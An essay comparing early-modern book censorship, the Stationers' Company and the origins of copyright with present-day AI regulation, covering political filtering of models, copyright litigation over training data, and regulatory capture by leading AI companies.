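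Churchmen were censored too. Jacques Hyacinthe Serry, a Dominican professor at Padua, belonged to the Congregation of the Index, yet several of his own works were on its list of forbidden books. Ten of the 173 published scholars at the Jesuits' university in Rome were censored at some point.

Each time the list of forbidden material grew to cover a new subject, somebody could argue that the subject threatened the faith as earlier ones had. Philosophy did bear on doctrine, and astronomy on scripture. The list could grow without any change in its purpose, because the people who applied the list also decided what counted as a threat.

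English law had the same weakness in the word "offensive". The Commons complained in 1695 that the word would have meant something else under James II, when books against Catholicism would have been deemed offensive. The journal on British History Online prints this as "would not have been deemed offensive", with a note that the original reads this way, but the argument makes sense only without the "not". The English category could widen without Parliament changing the Act, whereas Rome had to publish new entries to widen its Index.

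### Political filtering of AI models

AI developers now have tools whose use could widen in the same way. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods for making models safe work regardless of purpose, so a developer who can stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event. They define misuse fairly narrowly, as control that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see it. They do not want safety research to stop. They did no experiments of their own and rely on the press reports and studies they cite.

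The clearest case is China. A 2024 *Financial Times* report described companies there removing "problematic" material from training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords before the regulator tests the finished model. The authorities have also tried to control the material available to developers. In 2023 they blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets, while the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, was preparing a "mainstream values corpus" to show developers what the leadership considers safe. Chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot do not answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and they repeat the party's position on Taiwan.

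Some of this control reaches models whose developers never agreed to it. Ball and Hackemann cite several studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. They attribute this to the Chinese text available for training, which has already passed through state censorship, so a model that learns from it picks up the omissions. That seems plausible, because the developers had no obvious reason to add such a bias deliberately. The mechanism is much like the one in Blasutto and de la Croix's model, in which each generation learns from the works that remain after censorship. A user who asked the same question in English might never notice the difference.

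Ball and Hackemann also describe how the Trump administration has pressed companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Owners can also make political changes to a model without government pressure. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and the tone of its answers soon changed. These cases differ greatly from China's, where companies that refuse the government lose the right to operate. American users can also switch to a competing model, as long as some competitors have not made similar changes under pressure from the government or their owners.

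Most of these examples involve the later and cheaper stages of building a model. Ball and Hackemann compare three points of control. Changing the instructions a model receives when it runs is easy but has superficial effects. Training after pretraining has longer-lasting effects, although outsiders can sometimes undo them. Filtering the pretraining data changes what the model knows, but it requires access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power. A politician who wanted quick results would presumably ask for new instructions. Filtering would suit a government that wanted to limit what people can find out for a long time and could pressure the few companies that train large models.

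### Is technical data different from opinion?

Most researchers who want to filter training data want to remove material on biological weapons and have no political motive. They would say that this has nothing in common with hiding a massacre.

They have a good argument. A pamphlet against the bishops could do damage only by persuading people, and somebody else could publish a reply. Instructions for making a virus spread more easily work for anyone able to follow them, whatever that person believes, and no reply can change that. People also need to hear opinions they may dislike in order to judge their rulers, but hardly anyone needs laboratory measurements of what makes a virus more lethal, and the few who do could apply for access.

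Technical categories can also depend less on politics than "offensive" did. A change of king would have changed which books a licenser found offensive in 1695, but biologists who vote for different parties should usually agree on whether a dataset records which mutations help a virus infect human cells.

The main counterargument is that technical subjects have been drawn into politics before. Rome censored *De revolutionibus* because of what it implied, even though it wanted the book's observations for its calendar. Similarly, measurements of how an animal virus crosses between species might help somebody make it more dangerous, but they might also help show whether an outbreak began on a farm or in a laboratory. A government with something to hide could restrict those data on safety grounds, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was genuine. Ball and Hackemann expect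 governments to stretch the definition of harmful content in this way, possibly in the name of national security.

A developer could turn a weapons filter on criticism of a president just by giving it new labelled examples, but this is a weak reason for refusing to build biological filters. Chinese companies were already filtering for politics, and a crude list of names and dates can remove much of the material about a historical event. A law requiring developers to filter, with an office to check that they do, would be more worrying, because a later government could add a subject to the list without building anything new, much as Roman officials began with theologians and went on to poets.

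Technical data and opinion therefore differ in kind, but the difference protects people only if the rule is written to preserve it. A reasonable test is whether an opponent of the government, applying the rule to a document, would reach the same decision as a government official. The stricter Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, which cover data on what makes human viruses harmful, would probably pass. Rules against "harmful content" or "misinformation" would fail, as would the Chinese list of risks, which includes both subversion and the theft of trade secrets. Information about software flaws is a harder case because attackers and defenders need the same facts, and people might honestly disagree about whether publishing them does more harm than good.

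Even a well-defined rule could have effects beyond its target. The Venetian firms with one banned title seem to have suffered as much as those with several, so banning a small category of material may still have large side effects. A company worried about its reputation might drop all virology from its training data because a lawyer finds that simpler than deciding which papers are safe. A student might choose a subject that never requires applying to a committee, as Ricci perhaps did in choosing canon law.

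Nobody has measured whether restrictions on biological data would have this effect, but the Venetian study's method would suit the question. Researchers could compare the number of people entering virology before and after the rules take effect with the number entering a neighbouring field that the rules don't cover. They could do the same for the number of models that companies train on viral data. They would need to start collecting these figures before any restrictions began, to have a baseline.

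## Ownership of texts and copyright limits on training

A London printer with a licensed, inoffensive manuscript might still have been unable to print it because somebody else owned the title. The Stationers' register supported both censorship and property rights, and in 1695 the Commons objected to the property rights as strongly as to the censorship. Copyright similarly limits what AI developers can train on, whether or not the text is dangerous.

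### The register and the royal patents

A member of the Stationers' Company who entered a title in its register gained the sole right to print it, with no end date. Members sold these rights, split them into shares and left them to their widows. The system began as a private arrangement to stop members printing each other's books. The Star Chamber in 1637 and Parliament in 1662 made entry compulsory, which tied it to licensing. A printer who avoided the licenser usually had no entry either, so anyone could reprint his book if it sold well. Members therefore had a commercial reason to obey the press laws, and the government supported their property in return.

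The crown also granted printing patents independently of the register, and the Company itself acquired some of the best. In 1603 James I gave it the sole right to print psalm books, primers and almanacs, and senior members held shares in the business. Almanacs were especially profitable because customers needed a new one every year.

Four of the Commons' complaints of 1695, recorded in its journal on British History Online, concerned these rights. The second was that the Act of 1662 treated every patent as property even if the crown had no right to grant it. The third was that the Company, by controlling entry, could block "innocent and useful Books" and enter other people's work as belonging to its own members and friends. Members of Parliament also resented that neither House could order anything printed without an entry, although a secretary of state could.

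Their eighth complaint was that the Company had a monopoly on most Greek and Latin authors and the Act banned imports of the same books, so English scholars paid high prices for inaccurate editions and could not buy better ones from abroad. The thirteenth was that a binder or bookseller who handled a pirated copy faced a heavy fine, although he had no way of telling whether the owner of the title had printed it.

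### Fifty or seventy years

Much of this came from the philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke presented the reasons to the Commons. In 1693 Locke asked Clarke to "have some care of book-buyers as well as all of booksellers" (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*). In a longer commentary on the Act the next year, he mentioned the liberty to print but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" and their expensive, "scandalously ill printed" classics.

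Locke thought it absurd that anyone alive could own the works of authors who had died before Europe had printing. He accepted that a bookseller who bought a manuscript from a living author should have some protection, but suggested limiting it to perhaps 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the book's first publication.

On 11 February 1695 the Commons told a committee led by Clarke to prepare a bill to replace the Act. Four days later the Company held an emergency meeting and agreed to petition the Commons. The bill, which reached the Commons in March, kept licensing for books on religion, law and politics but included no property rights in books. In its petition, the Company warned that without such rights many widows would be "utterly ruined". Clarke and his ally John Freke told Locke that the court, the bishops and the Stationers all demanded security for property but meant different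 things by it. The court wanted to go on granting patents, and the Stationers wanted their register to decide who owned what. Clarke and Freke thought the bishops had joined in because property was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not".

Locke proposed that an author who delivered three copies for the king's library and the two universities should have the sole right to reprint the work for a fixed number of years. Clarke and Freke thought this unnecessary because they believed the ordinary courts would already compensate an owner. The bill failed in committee, and Deazley thinks the missing property clause was the main reason.

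### The Statute of Anne

Pre-publication licensing ended in the spring of 1695, and for fifteen years the Stationers had no statute to protect their titles. They first asked Parliament to restore licensing, because the licensing law had also protected their property. When that failed, they argued that piracy ruined authors and discouraged learning, an argument people could accept without supporting censorship.

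The Statute of Anne, passed by Parliament in 1710, gave the booksellers less than they wanted. The right to a new book belonged to its author, or to whoever had bought it from the author, for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. Owners of books already in print had 21 years. An owner still had to enter the title at Stationers' Hall before he could claim the penalties, but the clerk no longer had to check that the text had been approved. Parliament also allowed imports of books in Greek, Latin and other foreign languages, which dealt with Locke's complaint about the classics, and let customers complain to officials about excessive prices.

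The leading London booksellers then spent decades trying to win back their permanent rights in court. Their lawyers argued that authors had a natural right to their work, and in 1762 William Blackstone supported this with Locke's theory that labour creates property. Deazley doubts that Locke would have agreed, since Locke wanted Parliament to define the right and limit its length. The booksellers won in 1769. In 1774 the House of Lords ruled against a permanent right, in a case about cheap reprints by the Edinburgh bookseller Alexander Donaldson. The historian William St Clair has argued that prices of older books then fell and many more people could afford them.

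Copyright now lasts longer than Parliament allowed in 1710. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, it covers most new works for the author's life plus 70 years, the longest term Locke suggested. By 2026, copyright had expired on American books published through 1930. A developer who wants a model to write modern English therefore has to copy protected text, find text that its owners have released, or pay for permission.

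### What American courts have decided

American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied the doctrine to language models.

In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that the company had wrongly obtained millions of them from pirate websites. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. According to AP (2026), Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed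 91 per cent of them.

Judge Vince Chhabria was more sympathetic to authors in their case against Meta, although Meta won. In a slide, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarizes Chhabria's view as being that training is usually not fair use, but that the authors lost because of poor lawyering. Chhabria's theory, known as market dilution, is that a model trained on novels could flood the market with new ones and reduce authors' sales, even if it never reproduced their sentences. If other judges accepted this theory, most commercial training would need a licence, because most general models can produce something that competes with the works they learned from.

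Neither judge counted lost training fees as a harm. A missing fee is a loss only if the law entitles the owner to one, which was the question before them. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, replies that a real market for training licenses now exists, citing deals such as OpenAI's with the Associated Press in 2023, Amazon's with The New York Times in 2025 and Universal Music's with Nvidia in 2026. This argument is stronger than it was in 2023, though some companies probably signed partly to avoid being sued, and some of the deals cover current news or a working partnership as well as training.

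The first appeals court ruling went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, basing the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, or about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free judicial opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross's tool never showed the headnotes to lawyers, but this did not help Ross, because both products had the same purpose.

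The court stressed that Ross had not built a generative model. A general chatbot has a different purpose from a novel, so its developer has a better defence than Ross did. A small company that trains a specialist tool on the leading reference work in its field is in a position much closer to Ross's. Copyright may therefore be most restrictive for firms trying to displace an established one. Thomson Reuters says it refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. Ross closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeal ended.

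The largest pending case combines suits by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The federal government had already supported OpenAI. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that government lawyers called Chhabria's market dilution theory "deeply flawed" and dismissed the opposing view of the head of the US Copyright Office. They pointed out that Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and suggested that under this theory she would have owed him money whenever she published.

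The comparison fits the act of learning but leaves out scale. Didion published a few dozen books and essays a decade, while Chhabria was worried about software that can write a million. The law professor Matthew Sag mostly agrees with the government but thinks it goes too far in separating training from output. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them, and says a court could hardly ignore that when judging the training.

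### Opt-outs, blanket licences and blocked crawlers

The European Union lets developers copy text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, which online publishers must do in a form that software can read. Under the AI Act, developers must have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs, and must publish summaries of their training data, which are meant to help owners check that they do. An author can put a notice on her own website but not on sites that quote or pirate her work, and the summaries' categories are too broad to show her whether a developer used her book. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the exception did not protect OpenAI, which had infringed the rights in nine German songs because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them.

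The British government proposed a similar exception with an opt-out in December 2024. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, most respondents to the consultation wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and ministers retreated from the plan. In December 2025 a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed that developers should be able to train on any work they had lawfully obtained, without owners being able to refuse. Companies would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would pass it on to creators.

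Website owners have begun restricting AI crawlers without waiting for legislation. Most use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, owners had fully closed to AI crawlers about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so in July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also tested charging AI crawlers for each page.

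Governments did not design any of these rules to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, and copyright would do that badly. It protects wording but not facts, so a developer who cannot copy a virology textbook can train a model on open-access papers that contain much of the same information. Copyright may even push developers towards those papers. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including biomedical research papers. A developer who wanted a model without dangerous biological knowledge would still have to filter those papers.

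### When permission has a price

Licensing affects the market because it is a fixed cost, the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion, and the developer usually pays it before earning anything. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 a book for a three-year licence, half of it to the author. At that price 100,000 books, about half as many as in the Books3 collection, would cost $500 million. A company with 500 million users could recover that with a dollar from each over the three years, while a company with one million users would need $500 from each.

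Negotiating is expensive, so developers start by paying publishers with large catalogues, and small publishers may never receive an offer. *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites a Nieman Lab report that small publishers have seen little licensing revenue from OpenAI.

An owner can sell access to some developers and withhold it from others. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its content. That summer Reddit changed its crawler instructions, and search engines without an agreement, including Microsoft's Bing, could no longer show its recent posts. Most published deals with news companies do not appear to be exclusive, but a price that only a few companies can pay has much the same effect as exclusivity.

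Companies that collected training data early keep the benefits when sites later restrict access. Blocking crawlers in 2026 does not affect a model trained on a site's pages in 2022, or the skill and revenue its developer has gained since. The Licensing Act of 1662 gave existing printers a similar advantage over newcomers.

The US government has adopted this argument. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) warns that "only the largest technology companies might have the capital" for licences, and that the fees would mainly subsidise old media companies with large archives. In a footnote, the department takes no position on whether licensing would be financially feasible, even though its argument depends on who could afford it. But the Anthropic settlement supports the general point, since Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and continue operating,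 while Ross could not afford to defend itself.

Sag also does not believe that anyone could negotiate licenses for the billions of works in a modern training collection, though collecting societies such as ASCAP, which licenses music, can handle millions of rights. He expects a market only for concentrated, valuable sources such as Reddit. If he is right, a strict licensing rule would make much of the web legally unusable for training, because nobody could find the owners to pay them.

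### The case that free copying favours the giants

Publishers and authors answer that the largest companies already benefit most, because they take the text without paying. A spokesman for The New York Times accused the government of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar companies" against the creators whose work they stole. Matt Topic, a lawyer for the non-profit news site The Intercept, called the government's position an "uncompensated transfer of IP rights from news organizations to tech companies". Few small newsrooms can afford to sue to enforce their legal rights, so those rights are worth little to them. Nieman Lab notes that a favourable precedent would give them something to bargain with.

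Developers have trained on the web for years without paying for most of it, yet only a few companies build frontier models, because hardly any others can afford the computing power. Licence fees would raise a barrier to frontier development that is already too high for nearly everyone, so the government's warning about an oligopoly seems overstated for the most capable models.

The warning is more convincing for universities, non-profits and start-ups that train smaller models. A research group might spend a few million dollars on chips and have no money left for books. The Common Pile suggests what such groups could do without buying licences. EleutherAI and its partners trained two models on it, each with 7 billion parameters, that performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models at that size. Meta released those in 2023, so relying on free text put EleutherAI and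 its partners about two years behind.

Much depends on how the price is set. An owner could charge small developers less, as photograph agencies do with small customers. A royalty on revenue, like the one proposed in India, would cost a start-up almost nothing until it had sales. Because owners could not refuse a license, no company could buy exclusive access or keep its work from a rival as Thomson Reuters did. The royalty would also put one body in charge of collecting and dividing the money for a whole country's writers, a position similar to the one the Stationers held over the classics. That body would need published rates, outside auditors and a way for small authors to challenge their share. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could get books more cheaply by buying and scanning used copies for a few dollars each, but other courts may not follow the ruling, and the authors would earn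 nothing from those sales.

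## Printers and AI companies as enforcers

The Stationers' Company got its property rights partly in return for helping to police the press. Tudor governments had few officials, and printers could do things that officials could not, such as identifying who had printed an anonymous pamphlet from its worn type. Governments that want to control AI similarly need the industry's help, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

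### The bargain of 1557

Most London guilds could search their own trade for poor workmanship and for outsiders. Mary I's charter gave the Stationers' Company much broader powers. Nobody else could print without a royal patent, although City custom normally let a member of one guild take up another's trade. The Company could also search premises for seditious and heretical books, according to Shakespeare Documented, an online collection from the Folger Shakespeare Library. Its officers could imprison offenders for up to three months without trial and fine them £5, which the Company shared with the crown.

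The crown gained searchers who already knew every printing house in London and cost it nothing, while the Company gained a legal way to shut out its rivals. The historian John Feather, whom Deazley quotes, thinks the Company proposed the charter as an ordinary piece of business. Deazley explains that in 1586 the Star Chamber added its authority to the Company's internal rules, so a printer who broke a trade regulation was also defying a royal decree.

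The crown wanted searches to find heresy and sedition, while the Company mostly wanted them to find people who had printed its members' books.

### How the Stationers used their powers

The Company did little to check what books contained. Greg counted about 1,600 entries in its register between 1557 and 1571, and only about fifty record a licence from an outside authority, nearly always a bishop or archbishop. The Company's wardens approved the rest themselves. They licensed John King to print *A Sackful of News* shortly before the Privy Council condemned it as a lewd play, and in 1599 the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London ordered the burning of several books that the Company had licensed. Church officials approved 42 per cent of entries in the 1580s, up from 3 per cent in the 1560s, which suggests that the government no longer relied on the Company to check books.

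The Company was better at finding presses. In April 1588 its officers raided Robert Waldegrave's printing house, seized his press and type, and later destroyed the press. John Wolfe, who led the raid, had once printed illegally himself. In the early 1580s he had openly printed books that other people held the rights to, and he had also published Machiavelli in Italian under a false address. After a spell in prison he joined the Company, and by 1587 he was its beadle, the officer who carried out searches. The raid ruined Waldegrave's business, but six months later he was printing the first Marprelate tract on somebody else's press.

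By 1663 the royal government had begun to suspect the Stationers' Company, its own enforcer. In the tract that won him his post as Surveyor, Roger L'Estrange named a few writers of seditious pamphlets but filled the margins with the names of their printers and sellers. The Licensing Act had already made the Company share its searches with royal messengers. In the same year the Attorney General challenged the Company's charter in court, according to *Records of the Stationers' Company*, and suspended the case until L'Estrange could reach a settlement with the guild.

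Richard Atkyns made the same complaint to Parliament in 1664, in *The Original and Growth of Printing*. He wrote that the Act had achieved so little because Parliament had left its enforcement to the only people in a position to break it. The Stationers were "both Parties and Judges", and they had brought in few or none of the many scandalous books and pamphlets that printers had issued. Atkyns was not neutral, since he held the royal patent for printing law books, had spent more than £1,000 defending it in court, and wanted the crown to control printing directly. He also told a story, which historians no longer believe, about Henry VI's agents smuggling a Dutch printer to Oxford. But L'Estrange, whose job and interests were different, had reached much the same conclusion about the Company.

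L'Estrange was open to the same charge. The crown had given him the sole right to publish newsbooks, so he too was policing a trade in which he held a monopoly. The bookseller John Dunton later wrote that L'Estrange would overlook an unlicensed book if the printer's wife smiled at him, though this may be only gossip. Samuel Mearne, the king's bookbinder and one of the Company's leading officers, also drew complaints, and he sometimes used his powers of search oppressively. Reutcke finds that the Company, L'Estrange and Henry Compton, the Bishop of London, each used the Act to pursue their own interests. She suggests that Parliament kept renewing the Act because it was so flexible, and she doubts that anyone aimed to enforce it fully.

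The guild was also divided. In November 1660 a group of printers asked Charles II for a company of their own, because booksellers controlled the existing one. Deazley notes that they presented their plan as the only way to prevent seditious printing. The king did not grant it. Every group in the trade seems to have learned that a request for commercial advantage was more likely to succeed if it cited the threat of sedition.

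### What the Commons objected to in 1695

The Commons saw that the Act had protected the trade better than the state. The first reason they gave for dropping it, recorded in their journal on British History Online, was that it set no penalty for writing or printing sedition, which the ordinary courts punished anyway, but imposed "great and grievous Penalties" for matters that concerned neither church nor state.

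The Commons' twelfth reason concerned booksellers outside the Stationers' Company. They needed a bishop's licence to sell even harmless books anywhere in England, while members of the Company needed none. A bookseller in Norwich could therefore avoid the bishop by joining the Company in London, without making anyone safer. The Commons concluded that the rule forced people to buy their freedom to trade from the Stationers.

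The Commons objected to searches in their sixteenth reason. A royal messenger with a warrant from a secretary of state could search any house, by day or night, if he had probable reason to suspect it held unlicensed books. A warrant from the Master or a single warden was enough to search a Company member's home. A warden could therefore send searchers into a competitor's home and learn what that man was about to publish.

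The Commons' last reason was that Parliament had exempted John Streater by name from the whole Act, and they saw "no Cause to distinguish him from the rest of the Subjects of England". Streater, a former soldier and republican pamphleteer, printed law books as well as Atkyns's attack on the Company. Parliament gave no reason in the Act for exempting him, and the exemption was still on the statute book in 1695, nearly twenty years after his death.

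### Did money decide the press laws?

In *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), a study of English press law from the 1470s to 1710, Ali Ekber Cinar finds that governments welcomed printing at first and restricted it once it threatened them. Bargaining between interest groups then produced the rules. When the crown and the Stationers' Company were allied, only an outside shock such as the civil war could break their arrangement. Cinar argues that economic power, above all, decided who could influence the law.

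In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), Cinar compares the Stationers with today's technology giants, which influence how governments regulate AI. He concludes that people without both money and a direct stake in a technology are unlikely to affect its rules, and that a wide range of groups must take part if regulators are to avoid monopoly and censorship.

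Cinar's study is a broad interpretation based mainly on other historians' work, and he does not examine how well the laws were enforced. His two conclusions are also in tension, because inviting poorer groups to take part will achieve little if only rich ones have any influence.

Cinar's account fits the events of 1695 badly. The Stationers had more money and a larger stake than John Locke and his friends, and they still lost. Locke's friends had a member of Parliament, a good case on behalf of book buyers and, perhaps most usefully, an Act with an expiry date, so they only had to stop a renewal, not get a repeal through both Houses. The account fits the next fifteen years better, when the Stationers kept lobbying until Parliament passed a copyright law, though it gave them less than they wanted.

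### How AI rules could favour the leading companies

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be controlling. Companies may persuade the regulator to adopt weak rules, which helps the whole industry, or established companies may seek strict rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. The Stationers mostly wanted strict rules. Critics of the leading AI companies accuse them of seeking both kinds.

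The leading companies' most obvious advantage is knowledge. Officials cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and the developer has usually run more tests on it than anyone else. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but each developer writes its own. This makes sense while nobody agrees on the right tests, but it lets the companies decide much of what they will have to do.

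Companies also help write common standards. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants had much less access. The developers did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the code.

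In July 2024, Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047 by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred. The legislators made several of these changes, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to make the rules. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill. Anthropic's changes reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered, so they are evidence of influence but not of an attempt to keep out competitors. Anthropic has since drafted its own federal bill, which it was circulating in Congress in 2026.

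The cost of obeying rules can also favour large companies. Suppose testing, audits, security and lawyers cost a developer $10 million a year whatever its size. That would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, 2 per cent for one with $500 million, and half for one with $20 million. The real figure will vary, and some costs rise with the number of models, but a new developer would have to pay most of them before it had many customers.

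Enforcement through computing providers would come closest to what the Stationers did. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent chips to other developers and also build their own models. If the law required them to inspect what their customers were training, they would see competitors' work, much as the Stationers' wardens could. Requiring them to report only the size of very large training runs and the customers' identities would reveal less, but a rival could still use that information to predict when a new model was coming.

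AI companies already report distillation to the government. Masnick mentions that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote to a US Senate committee accusing Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of. Anthropic may well be right, but it competes with Alibaba, and it holds the records of the accounts and requests that would prove the accusation. Unlike the Stationers, it cannot punish the offender itself, so officials can check its evidence before anyone is punished. They should ask for the records and not rely on the company's summary.

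### What each company wanted for open models

Restrictions on open-weight models could help companies that sell access to closed ones. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed the July 2026 open letter when it first appeared, and points out that the leaders in closed models stood to gain most from a crackdown. Amazon, OpenAI and Google signed later, and Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August.

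In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can study and adapt. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since thieves can steal such models and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong. Their commercial argument is that customers who run their own models avoid depending on one supplier. On distillation, they want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying and no sweeping limits on a technique that many developers use.

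These are serious reasons, and the signatories also had money at stake. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that people use to run open models, and Meta had built much of its reputation among developers by publishing weights. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models but have also released smaller open ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July. He said he had "never advocated" a ban and rejected the charge that Anthropic was protecting its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In its published position, Anthropic calls for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei doubts that defenders will always benefit as much as attackers.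 He is most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to deliver.

Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, replied that the argument about China is a matter of American policy rather than safety, since Anthropic sells its own models to the US government and for defence work. The Next Web compared the company's position with its protest a month earlier, when the government restricted Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had complained then that other models already had the ability that worried officials, and had warned that the precedent could stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Supporters of open weights make similar arguments against restrictions on open-weight models. The June order singled out two models, whereas Anthropic now proposes a general test. Still, after having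 its own models restricted overnight, Anthropic should want the test to have clear criteria for passing and a right of appeal.

The same test would affect developers differently. If evaluators found that a closed model could help with a biological weapon, its developer could add monitoring, restrict the risky features to vetted customers and retake the test. A developer who planned to publish the weights could not rely on these safeguards, because users could remove them. A neutral rule would therefore stop more open models than closed ones and would help Anthropic, even if Anthropic's only motive were safety. The rule may still be justified, because weights that nobody can recall are harder to make safe. The dispute is over how dangerous the models are, which regulators can learn only by testing them.

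Anthropic also relaxed its safety policy in February 2026, dropping its promises to pause development unilaterally. It said a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on. It has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier.

Some of Anthropic's critics think it does too little about safety, and others think it uses safety to hold competitors back. These complaints could both be true, because a company can honestly believe in a rule and still apply it more gently to itself. The Stationers faced similar accusations, and both had some truth in them. In the 1660s L'Estrange accused them of being soft on their own members, and in 1695 the Commons accused them of obstructing everyone else.

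### Reasons to worry less

AI laws so far have mostly spared small companies. A revenue test exempts them from SB 53's strictest duties, and very few companies have used enough compute to come under the European Union's duties for systemic risk. In the example above, the company with revenue of $20 million would pay little or nothing. English press law, by contrast, let established printers stay in business and kept newcomers out.

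A revenue threshold could let a start-up with little income but billions of dollars of investment train a dangerous model and escape the strictest duties. It could also miss a developer that earns almost nothing from its model because it gives the weights away. These gaps are a reason to combine revenue with compute or test results, but they don't suggest that the laws protect incumbents.

Governments can also employ their own experts. The UK AI Security Institute hired researchers from the leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has tested frontier models before release. Nobody in Charles II's government could have examined a press without a printer's help. The Institute still depends on developers to grant access voluntarily, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Legislators could fix this by making access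 compulsory above a threshold.

Oversight may be easier when there are only a few companies. An official can get to know the laboratories of five companies and quickly find out if one is hiding something, but could not do this with five hundred. The Star Chamber used this reasoning when it limited London to twenty master printers. But a regulator that oversees only five companies may also come to depend on them. A government that uses their models in its own offices will hesitate to shut one down, and the companies will know that it is reluctant.

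Strict rules do not always help the largest firms. In Venice, the three biggest publishers lost their lead when the Roman Index was enforced, because they had printed books that Rome later banned. An AI company with a careless past could lose its lead in the same way, through copyright damages or a tough safety test.

### Telling capture from useful advice

Almost any rule that a leading company supports will have both a safety reason and a commercial one, and nobody can know which one motivates its executives. Examining what the rule does and who it affects is more useful than arguing about motives.

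A good way to judge a company's proposed rule is to check whether it would ever have stopped that company. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google supports a safety test, for example, outside evaluators could run it on models the company has already released. A test that all of the company's own models pass easily and most competitors' models fail deserves suspicion. It could still be fair if the company's models really are safer, but independent evaluators would have to confirm that.

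Legislators could also publish each draft of a bill and the changes that companies requested. Readers could then see whether a company had asked for a clearer definition of a dangerous ability, which only an expert might know how to write, or for an exemption that fit its own products. Once a law was in force, researchers could count how often the authorities investigated large and small developers for similar conduct, and whether fewer new companies entered the market than in a comparable country without the law. The Venetian study used this kind of comparison. If investigations depended on how severe the risk was and new companies kept entering the market, the companies' advice was probably useful.

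The Stationers' history supports some specific choices in designing AI enforcement:

- Inspectors should not compete with the people they inspect. A government that needs the industry's knowledge can hire people away from it, pay them well, and stop them from holding shares in the companies they oversee.
- Governments should pay enforcers with money. The crown paid the Stationers in market power, so every search was also a chance to protect their trade. Computing providers could charge a fee for reporting large training runs, with no say over who may buy chips.
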